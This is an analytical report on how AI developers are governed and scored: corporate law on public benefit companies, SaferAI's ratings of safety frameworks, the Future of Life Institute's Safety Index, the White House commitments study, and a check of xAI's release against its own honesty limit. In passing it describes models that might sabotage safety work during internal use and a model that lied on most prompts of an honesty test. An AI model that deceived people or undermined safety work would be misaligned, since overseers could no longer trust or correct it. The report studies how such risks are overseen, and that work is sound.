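Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA makes a more technical criticism of OpenAI in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, whose abstract appears on LexBlog. Delaware designed the PBC for businesses that wanted to add a public purpose, but OpenAI already had one and used the form to legitimise profit. Goldblatt argues that OpenAI's structure creates friction but "fires on the wrong triggers".

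### Who can enforce a public purpose

A public purpose in a charter has little force if nobody can sue the directors to enforce it. In Delaware only shareholders can sue, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth.

Anthropic's listing therefore made a lawsuit much easier to start. In February 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, a 2% stake was worth $7.6 billion. A few wealthy critics could now buy enough shares to qualify. OpenAI is still private. The Foundation and Microsoft each held about a quarter of its shares after the 2025 restructuring, but smaller shareholders would have to combine their holdings to qualify.

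A lawsuit would be much harder to win than to file. Delaware directors satisfy their duty to balance profit, public purpose and other interests if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, unless their decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The law doesn't set a minimum weight for any of the three, so it would be difficult to challenge a board that gave the public purpose 5% of the weight and profit most of the rest, or the reverse. According to Fried and Reiter, Delaware's courts have given no guidance on how to strike the balance, and OpenAI's directors would not have to pay damages for getting it wrong unless they had a personal conflict.

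OpenAI's charter is stricter about safety and security issues, on which directors may consider only the mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware can also act against the Foundation if it neglects that mission, but Fried and Reiter doubt that these officials have the will, means or political influence to do so effectively. California's attorney general has since shown some will by suing OpenAI, though under laws that apply to any company.

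xAI's former purpose, to create "a material positive impact on society and the environment", comes from a model law that Nevada and many other states used as a template. Under the model law, the company itself can sue its directors for neglecting the purpose, as can a shareholder, a director or an owner of at least 5% of a parent company. The public can't sue, and nobody can win money damages. Nevada does give outsiders more information than Delaware does. A benefit corporation there has to publish its annual benefit reports, although it may leave out directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information. xAI escaped all of these duties when it dropped its benefit status.

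In *Coming Soon* (2026), an announcement of her study, Lévesque expects stock market listings to weaken companies' incentives to put their missions first. She also expects listings to give critics new tools, such as shareholder activism and the stricter accountability that securities law imposes on listed companies.

Activists can buy shares and propose, for example, that a company report on how its board reviews dangerous models. The founders of Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet have enough votes to defeat any such proposal on their own. A large vote in favour would still embarrass the company and might persuade a board that cares about its reputation.

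Securities law can be enforced without the founders' goodwill. Investors who lose money because a listed company made a materially misleading statement can sue it, and so can the federal regulator. American courts usually consider a promise to benefit humanity too vague to mislead anyone. A false statement that a board committee reviews every major release would be much easier to challenge, which is one reason to press companies for specific descriptions of their oversight. But any damages go to investors, and the law punishes deception rather than recklessness, so a company that openly warned investors it would sometimes put profit ahead of safety would face little risk of losing such a lawsuit.

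## Line-by-line scoring of safety frameworks

Three companies are too few to show how a trust or a nonprofit affects safety. But twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and analysts can compare them one promise at a time. SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI developers manage risk, did this in unusual detail and gave the best framework 34%.

### How a framework should work

A safety framework consists mostly of promises that if a model can do something dangerous, the company will have certain protections in place before going further. Meta's first framework is a useful example because it describes the harms Meta wanted to prevent.

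The company begins by identifying a risk. One risk Meta identified was a model that could break into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish without human help. The company then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which the risk becomes serious. For this risk, one warning sign was a model that could solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. Staff test new models against the threshold, ideally working as hard to draw out the models' abilities as a real attacker would.

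When a model crosses the threshold, the company applies safeguards, such as protecting the model from theft, blocking dangerous requests or restricting who can use it. A precise framework would also set a standard for the safeguards, for example that fewer than 1% of attempts to trick the model may succeed. None of the twelve companies had published such a number.

Someone then has to decide whether to go ahead. The company records the decision and the evidence, and repeats the process as models and threats change. Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test again every three months, or sooner if performance increased sixfold.

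A safety framework depends on what the company does when a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready, because the threshold has no effect if the company continues anyway.

### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI turned this process into 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance.

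The researchers scored each company on each criterion, using seven levels from 0% to 100%, and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores. A commitment worded as "we will" scored higher than one worded as "we may consider". The researchers read only the frameworks, so a company got no credit for a practice it had described only in a system card.

Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI had 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately set a standard that no AI company meets yet. For example, all twelve companies scored 0% on expressing their risk tolerance as a probability multiplied by a severity.

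Anthropic scored highest on governance, with 49%. G42, an Emirati company, came second with 38%, though SaferAI discloses that it helped to write G42's framework. OpenAI scored 35%, Microsoft 25%, Amazon 21%, xAI 16%, Meta 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

The study compares these results with two figures. The first is the median governance score of 20%, which lies between Amazon's score and Naver's 18%. The second is a "peer ceiling" of 75%. To calculate it, the researchers took the best score any company achieved on each of the 20 governance criteria and combined these scores using the usual weights. This is the score a hypothetical framework would get if it had G42's management committee, Anthropic's risk officer, OpenAI's board committee and so on.

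Every part of this imaginary framework already exists in a real one, so a company can't easily argue that such promises are impossible to make. The ceiling is weaker evidence that one company could keep them all. It would also be well above the median even if scores varied at random, because it uses the best of twelve results for each part.

The ceiling for analysing and evaluating risks is only 39%, so even the best parts of existing frameworks are poor in this area. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may still need to invent good methods for it, but could copy existing ones for governance.

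The study's summaries contain some mistakes. The study praises Google DeepMind in its summary for naming three councils, but says in its detailed analysis that version 3.0 of the company's framework removed those names. In its summary of NVIDIA, the study praises the company's "robust risk modeling methodology" and then criticises the company for "lacking risk modeling". The individual scores and quotations are more reliable than the summaries.

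### From a sentence to a score

One criterion is whether a board committee oversees all decisions involving risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from management, and that the board "may reverse a decision". SaferAI gave this 90%. The word "may" does not weaken the provision, because it gives the board the power to reverse decisions.

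Anthropic scored 25%. Its board approved the policy and received reports on models' abilities and safeguards, but the policy didn't name a committee.

The criterion makes up half of the oversight section, which is 20% of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. It counts for 2.5% of the total. OpenAI gained about 2.3 points from it and Anthropic about 0.6. That difference is larger than the one-point gap between their overall scores, so Anthropic's first place doesn't mean much.

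Naver also scored 90%, for a board or risk committee that makes the final decision itself. A committee that must approve a release can therefore get the same score as one that may step in to stop it, but outsiders need to know which kind the SSC is.

Anthropic now has a board committee on safety and risk, but it would gain marks for it only by describing the committee in its framework. It scored 75% on a separate criterion for the Long-Term Benefit Trust because the trustees received reports and the company consulted them on policy changes. The quotations behind this score omit the trust's main power, to elect most of the directors.

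### Functions borrowed from older industries

Banks, airlines and nuclear operators try to separate the people who take risks from the people who check those risks. Many use a model called the three lines of defence. Managers in the first line make decisions and are responsible for the risks. Risk officers and committees in the second line advise and challenge those managers. Internal auditors, the third line, check that the first two lines are doing their jobs.

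| Function | Its job | Frameworks with the highest scores | Companies scoring 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owner | Answers for a particular risk | Microsoft (75%) | 4 |
| Management risk committee | Brings executives together to decide on risks | G42 (90%) | 9 |
| Advisory committee | Advises management before it decides | OpenAI (90%) | 6 |
| Executive risk officer | Runs the risk process without owning the risks | Anthropic (75%) | 8 |
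| Internal audit | Checks risks and controls from inside the company | Microsoft (50%) | 7 |
| External audit | Checks them from outside | G42 (90%), Anthropic (75%) | 1 |
| Board risk committee | Oversees management's decisions | OpenAI and Naver (90%) | 7 |

Some of these scores make the companies look better than they are. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves decisions about training and releasing models and makes sure the company follows its policy. A bank would normally give these jobs to different people, because someone who approved a decision is badly placed to challenge it. Anthropic also limited its yearly outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had written a risk report without checking whether the report was right.

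Other scores probably understate the governance a company has. Amazon scored 0% on internal audit, but a company of its size almost certainly has internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues suggest that large companies may not have written their existing governance into their AI frameworks.

That may still be a real gap. Amazon promised that if a model crosses a threshold, it will report the model to its chief security officer, its lawyers and the senior vice president in charge of the team that developed it, but it didn't mention the board. Internal auditors can't help much unless someone has asked them to look at AI models.

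### What has changed since the study

SaferAI scored documents from 2025, and three of the leading companies have since replaced theirs. Anthropic made the biggest changes. It had built version 2.2 around AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that a model needed once it reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July and starts with recommendations for the whole industry, then covers a roadmap for the company's own safety work and the contents and outside review of its risk reports. The safety levels now appear in an appendix.

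Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, covers the risk that people lose control of an AI system, as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. SaferAI had criticised Meta's previous framework for leaving out loss of control.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the version Google published the same month requires stronger security for models that people could misuse, including protection against insiders and well-funded criminals.

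SaferAI compared earlier versions and found that the three councils' names were already missing from version 3.0 in September 2025. "Google DeepMind" became "Google" only in version 3.1, which rules out the renaming as an innocent explanation for their disappearance. Version 3.0 also made one threshold vaguer. Google DeepMind had originally given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration, but version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress.

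OpenAI had not replaced its framework by September 2026. When it published its separate Frontier Governance Framework, it said the older framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

The August 2025 xAI framework that SaferAI scored is weaker than the company's draft from that February. In the draft, xAI promised to let outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain situations. It later dropped the promise of outside tests and wrote "we may notify" instead. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at xAI or Google DeepMind. They point out that a company can have good reasons to revise a promise, but outsiders can't judge them unless the company publishes them.

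### Pledges to pause

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached red lines. Its expert reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts, though the accusation fits some of them better than others.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

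But version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already gave the company some flexibility. If a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". It could also lower its requirements if a competitor had developed equally dangerous abilities without equivalent safeguards, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and push the US government to regulate.

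Anthropic's pledge on halting development had so little effect on its score that a reader who looked only at the total would barely notice the pledge had gone. SaferAI's criterion on halting development counts for 3.25% of the total, and Anthropic got half marks. If it had got none, it would have lost 1.6 points and fallen just behind OpenAI.

OpenAI weakened its pledge but still promises to "halt further development" if a model reaches Critical, the most dangerous level, without adequate safeguards. In 2025 it added a clause that lets it take competitors' lower standards into account. The pledge became relevant a month after the Future of Life Institute's report, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its Astra model. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing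 that month, which suggests that the framework had some effect.

Google DeepMind's commitments were limited from the start. SaferAI gave it 10% for its policy on halting development, and the company had previously written only that its response "may" include a pause. It had also made its safeguards depend partly on other companies adopting similar ones. Version 3.0 of its framework went further and let the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with competitors' models. This made an already vague commitment weaker, which is less serious than breaking a firm one.

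SaferAI praised Meta's first framework for its clear commitment to stop development, but the commitment covered only models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Meta would no longer have to stop once a rival's model could enable the same catastrophe, so its pledge depended on competitors from the beginning.

Anthropic published the most extensive reasons for its change. It said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years, and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, argued that rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, because if one test result would automatically stop a company's most valuable project, staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model fell just short of the threshold.

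OpenAI and Meta presented their revisions as improvements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most", and Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) described its new framework as "more rigorous". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made the argument about competitors more openly in a 2025 report. It warned that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others went ahead with weaker safeguards.

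This argument has some merit, because a pause by one company may do little except give the lead to a less careful one. But if every company measures itself against the others, each can use someone else's low standards to justify its own. One company releases a dangerous model, a second argues that its own model adds little to the existing risk, and a third makes the same argument by pointing to the first two. Each may be right about its own contribution while the total risk keeps growing.

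The Future of Life Institute contrasts the weaker pledges with companies' public calls for a pause. A company can, without contradiction, support a pause that binds everyone while refusing to stop alone, but its restraint then depends on an agreement that doesn't exist yet. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had established a durable alternative. California's SB 53 doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't require companies to promise a pause.

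### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Someone could still steal the model, and staff could misuse it. A model with access to the company's code might also interfere with safety work or help build a more dangerous successor. If the company reviews models only before public release, these risks may go unchecked until staff already rely on the model. Customers and independent researchers can't find problems in it either, because they have never used it.

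None of SaferAI's 65 criteria specifically covers whether anyone must review a model before internal use. A company could therefore get a high score without requiring such a review.

The frameworks themselves vary:

- OpenAI's review process covers important AI agents that it deploys only internally, if they substantially advance what AI can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the new attention to models that might act against the company's wishes during internal use, but considered the proposed safeguards inadequate.
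- Google DeepMind expanded its oversight of internal deployment in version 3.0, as iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported. Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. Smaller trials may not qualify.
- Anthropic's version 2.2 applied the same conditions to storing a model as to deploying it, so the company could not avoid them by keeping a model to itself. Version 3 relies more on regular risk reports, which are less useful as a check if they come out after staff have started using a model.
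- Meta's first framework restricted access to models at its highest risk level to a small number of experts. This limits internal use, but is not the same as an independent review.
- xAI planned to measure how much of its code its models write. The result could warn the company that it was relying heavily on AI, but nobody would have to approve anything.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review safeguards before using a model extensively internally, but each company still decides what the review involves and who can stop that use.

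### Good writing or safe conduct

A company can score well under this method by writing a good framework, even if its practices are poor. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked only whether frameworks describe certain processes, not whether the processes work or whether companies follow them.

xAI is the best example of the problem. It scored 58% on risk culture, compared with 20% for OpenAI, partly because it promised to protect whistleblowers and wrote that it "seriously considers safety and security". Yet in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite having committed to share test results. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had the lowest governance score of the five leading developers, although it has a forum that approves releases and Google later withheld its most powerful model from the public.

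Companies outside the leading five had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may have better ideas about managing risk, or they may find it easy to make strict promises because their models are unlikely to trigger those promises. G42 placed third overall. SaferAI may have helped it write a better framework, but people who know what a rubric rewards can also write to please the scorers.

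Still, companies don't get marks just for writing a lot. Google DeepMind lost marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", however much explanation surrounded them. Specific promises also make bad conduct easier to prove. Critics could show that xAI had broken its commitment over Grok 4 because the company had put it in writing.

A better test would compare each company's score with how often it keeps its promises, but the researchers leave that to future work. The Future of Life Institute's grades offer a rough comparison because they cover more than frameworks. SaferAI and the institute both put Anthropic first, OpenAI at or near the top, and xAI last among the five leading developers. They disagree about the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which were only one point apart in SaferAI's ranking.

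SaferAI's governance scores match the institute's grades much less closely. SaferAI put xAI ahead of both Meta and Google DeepMind on governance, while the institute gave xAI a failing grade overall. Even the agreement on overall rankings is weak evidence about conduct, because both groups rely heavily on what companies publish. A high governance score mainly means that a company has made more specific promises that outsiders can check.

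## Scorecards by expert panels and fixed rubrics

A safety framework doesn't show how a company treats staff who complain, or what it does when its products hurt someone. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index tries to cover such conduct by having a panel of experts grade each company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed list of yes-or-no questions to check whether 16 companies kept their promises to the US government. OpenAI scored highest on the yes-or-no questions, with 83%, but the expert panel gave it a C.

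### How the experts grade

The Summer 2026 edition of the Index, the fourth so far, covers nine companies and 37 indicators. An indicator is a topic on which the institute's staff collect evidence, such as whether outsiders test a model before its release. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). The existential safety domain covers companies' plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

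Staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026, from company documents, research papers, safety benchmarks and news reports. They also sent every company a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned it.

Seven experts then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They had a written standard for each grade but no fixed weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could treat a lawsuit as decisive while another ignored it. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

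| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

OpenAI has a C in the institute's table but a C+ in the paragraph above it. The C is probably right. Anthropic's 2.66 was not rounded up to a B-, which is worth 2.7, so a company apparently has to reach a grade's value to receive it, and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. The institute marks the C as a decline from OpenAI's C+ in the previous edition, but the underlying score may have barely moved. The institute also added two indicators and one reviewer between the editions, which could easily shift a score by a few hundredths.

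### Why Anthropic got a B for governance and Google a C-

Under the Future of Life Institute's standards for this domain, a B means the company has defined governance roles with minor gaps in enforcement or transparency. A C means it has basic mechanisms that are unclear or inconsistently applied. An F means governance is absent or exists only in name.

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and the fourth covers the company's legal structure. Reviewers address who can stop a dangerous release mainly in the safety frameworks domain, where they criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group and Google DeepMind for unclear decision-making authority. Anyone who reads only the governance grade will miss these criticisms.

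Anthropic did well on all four indicators. It has the Long-Term Benefit Trust and a public whistleblowing policy, and the institute found no recent reports of retaliation. OpenAI also has an unusual structure and a public whistleblowing policy, but reviewers thought its treatment of staff didn't match the policy. They said the same of Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba.

The institute's staff scored Anthropic's whistleblowing policies 5.7 out of 10 and Google's 5.6, so policy quality can't explain much of the gap between the two companies' grades. Google's lower grade more likely reflects the complaints against it, its lack of a public policy and its ordinary corporate structure, which the evidence sheet covers in one line.

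The failing grades mostly reflect a lack of evidence. Reviewers found little to assess at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, though some noted that nobody had reported retaliation there either. Alibaba got a slightly better grade, even though its file includes the dismissal of an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Its whistleblowing policy scored 0.5 out of 10, the same as Mistral's and lower than xAI's. The published evidence doesn't explain why Alibaba got a D- while Mistral and xAI got an F, so the difference may reflect how individual reviewers weighed limited evidence.

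Some of the evidence on corporate structure was old. The institute marked its entry for Anthropic as unchanged since summer 2025, so the sheet omitted that one of the trust's board seats had been vacant since May 2026. OpenAI's entry dated from winter 2025. It mentioned the Safety and Security Committee, but not the committee's power to halt releases or the two delays its chair had described in court. Reviewers may have known these facts, but Anthropic's B is still a grade for the company as it was before its stock market listing strengthened the founders' control.

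### How far one reviewer can move a score

If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, a reviewer who marked one company a full point higher in every domain would have raised its overall score by one seventh of a point, or about 0.14.

Not every reviewer graded every domain, and the Future of Life Institute doesn't say in its account of the method how many people graded each domain. If *n* people grade a domain, each has a 1/*n* share in that domain's score and a 1/(6*n*) share in the overall score. With four graders per domain, someone who grades all six domains has a total share of 0.25, while someone who grades only one has a share of about 0.04.

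The figure of 0.14 is still correct as an average. However the institute divides the work, the seven reviewers' shares add up to one, so the average is one seventh.

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's scores are 0.27 apart. One reviewer with an average share of the grading could have reversed their order only by marking Google almost a full point higher and OpenAI almost a full point lower in everything. Two such reviewers could have done it just by marking Google a point higher. One eccentric reviewer is therefore unlikely to have changed the order, but replacing two reviewers might change it.

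Lower down the table, small differences matter more than they should. Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba is meaningless. xAI failed by 0.05 and would have received a D- if a single average reviewer had scored it half a point higher.

Grades for a single domain are even less stable. If three people graded governance, one of them could move a company's grade by a third of a point, or about one step on the letter scale. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are one step apart in that domain, so their order is uncertain. Anthropic leads OpenAI by at least 0.7 points, a gap that would be much harder for one reviewer to close.

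The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. A C average can come from three Cs or from an A, a C and an F, so readers can't tell whether the panel agreed that OpenAI's governance was mediocre or was split over whether it was excellent or failing. Confidentiality may make reviewers more candid, especially academics who want research grants or special access to models from the companies they grade. The institute could protect reviewers and still publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without naming who gave them.

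### Thirty questions about eight promises

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting children and helping to fight climate change.

Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, a company counted as having "empowered" its trust and safety team if it publicly identified the team and showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The researchers used only what companies had published by the end of 2024. If they found no adequate public evidence, the company scored zero on that indicator.

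Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team then discussed the rest and settled on final scores. The researchers call the initial agreement substantial, but two people who answered yes at random about half the time would agree on about half the questions. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a level statisticians usually call moderate.

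OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), Anthropic 24 (80%), Google 23 (76.7%) and Microsoft 22 (73.3%). Apple came last with four (13.3%). OpenAI led Anthropic by one indicator, but the two scorers initially disagreed on an average of seven indicators per company. The text of the study's earlier version puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft level at 83.3%, but that version's table shows lower scores for Anthropic and Microsoft.

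The average also depends on the version, and is 52% in the earlier one. In the version that Wang and colleagues published at a conference, it is 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the results. The full table of scores supports 53.3%.

The companies did worst on securing model weights. Both abstracts give an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. Those 11 include the software company Palantir, which has full marks for this commitment in the earlier version's table. If zero is correct, the average is 16.7%. If the table is correct, the average is 22.9% and only ten companies scored zero. The conference paper gives the 22.9% average but lists 11 companies at zero, and these can't both be correct.

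Neither figure shows that companies leave their weights unprotected, because the commitment required them to secure the weights but not to publish how. A company may have good reasons to keep the details from thieves. Some of the signatories also develop few models of their own. The Future of Life Institute left weight security out of the Index because companies rarely disclose enough to compare. Saying nothing about the subject therefore doesn't affect a company's Index score, but it can lose the company up to three points out of 30 in the other scorecard.

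The rule helped companies on watermarking. Fourteen got full marks for making AI-generated images and sound identifiable, many of them because they made no models that generate images or sound. Each of those companies got four points for a promise that didn't apply to it, the same number Apple earned in total.

### Why OpenAI can score 83% and get a C

| | AI Safety Index | White House study |
|---|---|---|
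| What it measures | How responsibly companies develop and use advanced AI | Public evidence that companies kept eight promises |
| Companies | 9 | 16 |
| Latest evidence | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Sources | Company documents, surveys, news, benchmarks | Companies' own publications |
| Scoring | Letter grades from experts | Yes or no |
| Scores behind the averages | Confidential | Published with reasons |
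| OpenAI | C, second place | 83%, first place |
| Meta | D+, fourth place | 67%, joint fifth place |

The two results for OpenAI are compatible, because a company can keep most of its promises without having promised much. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming (testing models with attacks) because its internal and external tests covered the listed risks. The experts on the Index also thought its testing relatively broad, but they gave it only a C+ for risk assessment. Among other things, OpenAI had told the institute that outsiders finished their tests only after staff had been using a model widely for some time. The White House commitments didn't require testing to be finished before internal use, so this delay didn't lower OpenAI's score from Wang and colleagues.

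The choice of sources also affects the score. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child protection organisations. Encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation, but their rule was to credit constructive steps and disregard contradictory behaviour. The Future of Life Institute, which also used news and court cases, gave Meta a D- for current harms. One of its reviewers called Meta "notorious" on children's safety and cited a $375 million jury finding.

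Anthropic trails OpenAI in the White House study only because of a commitment to "address society's greatest challenges", which includes supporting education and research on problems such as climate change. Anthropic scored zero on the commitment's three indicators and OpenAI scored two. Without them, Anthropic would lead by 24 points to 23. The Index has no equivalent of this commitment, which is unlikely to reveal much about whether a company can control a dangerous model.

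Weights can also change how the companies rank. If the eight commitments count equally, instead of the 30 indicators, the average score for all companies falls to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google.

None of the 30 indicators concerns a company's board, its voting shares or who can overrule the chief executive. The closest indicator covers empowering trust and safety teams, and OpenAI failed it. OpenAI's 83% is therefore evidence of testing and disclosure, and gives almost no information about who can hold its leaders to account.

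Some scorecards also share evidence. For its safety frameworks domain, the institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and evidence SaferAI had collected, though the institute's own panel did the grading. Both organisations put Anthropic first for its framework, but these aren't two independent findings because they rely on some of the same evidence.

### Survey answers and the sponsor's priorities

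Two of the Index's ten information sharing indicators give companies credit for answering the survey and for endorsing the institute's statement on superintelligence. Reviewers could give these two no weight, but if they weighted all ten equally, each would make up one sixtieth of the overall score. Going from an F to an A on both would then add about 0.13 to that score, which is half the gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

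Survey answers probably matter more as evidence for other indicators. Google has no public whistleblowing policy for its AI staff, and its score of 5.6 for policy quality came from its survey answers. The institute can't verify such answers, but it publishes them, so employees and journalists have a chance to contradict them.

xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey. Reviewers also complained about gaps in its testing and about reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of children, so it isn't clear how much the missing survey mattered.

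The Future of Life Institute lists the Index on its home page next to campaigns such as Protect What's Human. The institute's priorities are most visible in the existential safety domain, which counts for a sixth of the overall score. Six of the nine companies failed that domain, and none scored above a D+. If the institute dropped it, Anthropic would rise to a B- and OpenAI to a C+, but the top four would stay in the same order, so the institute's priorities affect the industry's grades more than the ranking of the leading companies.

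That still matters, because journalists report the overall verdict as well as the ranking. In the headline *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), AFP calls the institute a think tank, and someone who read only the headline would not know that the institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. The verdict may well be right, but it depends on how much weight someone gives to plans for AI systems that don't exist yet, and the institute and its panel give those plans a lot of weight.

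### Do companies change what they do, or what they publish?

The Future of Life Institute wants the Index to put reputational pressure on companies. Its website lists improvements that each company could make "with relatively modest effort". For Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, the list starts with publishing a safety framework and a governance structure. These companies could do this without changing how they build or release models. The Institute asks more of OpenAI, such as assessing a model's risks before staff use it widely.

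Meta is the company most likely to have responded to its grade. It rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework and, according to reviewers, doing more internal and external testing of its models. The additional testing would be a real change in practice. But Meta might have made the same changes without being graded, because it had also changed its AI leadership, and California's SB 53 had made frameworks compulsory for large developers in January 2026.

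Anthropic's grades suggest that the pressure is weak. One reviewer said the company's retreat from its pledge to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Despite plenty of criticism in the report, Anthropic got the highest grade for its framework, a B-, and kept its overall C+.

The White House study can't show whether the commitments changed anything either, because the researchers didn't measure what companies were doing before they signed. In the conference version, Wang and colleagues report an average score of 69% for the companies that signed in July 2023 and 44.6% for those that signed in September. They suspect the early signatories' business practices already fit the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. The forum includes some of the largest technology companies, which can also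 afford to hire more people to write documentation.

Companies' own accounts don't settle whether they kept their promises. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information with governments and other companies by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers disagreed because they read the promise as requiring more than public disclosure. They recommend that future commitments be more specific and suit each company's role, and that companies publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each one. These reports should also help show what companies would have done without the commitments. Anyone assessing the Joint Commitment that six companies signed in September 2026 could start with the same requests.

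A scorecard may also work through people outside the companies. Wang and colleagues cite research on an older index that ranks technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. That research drew on internal documents and interviews with companies and civil society groups, and found that the index had given campaigners clear and newsworthy information. Campaigners could use a company's bad grade to argue for a law even if the company did nothing.

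To separate practice from disclosure, an analyst would have to track measures that a company can't improve just by writing about them. The Index includes a few, such as results on outside safety benchmarks, although companies can train their models to do well on a known test. The record of serious incidents is harder to improve that way, but the institute added that indicator only in the summer of 2026, so there are no earlier results for comparison.

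## Checking model releases against a company's own published rules

An analyst can take one sentence from a company's safety framework, work out what it requires and when, and check whether the company did it the next time it released a model. A missed promise is harder to dispute than a scorecard grade, which covers dozens of topics, because people can reasonably disagree about how much each topic should count.

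### From a promise to a release

The clearest example involves xAI. In August 2025 the company published a framework saying it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9% on that measure, according to Gallagher's article for the nonprofit watchdog the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

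xAI's safety policy set a limit that required the company to hold its coding model back until the model's score improved. xAI released the model even though its own figure showed that the score had not improved. Drew, in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, credits another watchdog, AI Lab Watch, with pointing out the mismatch.

xAI's defence was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when it acts on its own, as coding agents do. But an analyst doesn't have to settle that argument. It is enough to check whether the framework exempted coding models before the release, because an exemption announced afterwards is a new rule. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it is presumably the rate of lying.)

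California's SB 53 wasn't yet in force, so xAI faced no legal penalty. Few promises contain a number, as this one does, and most disputes are about the wording.

### The Midas Project's case against OpenAI

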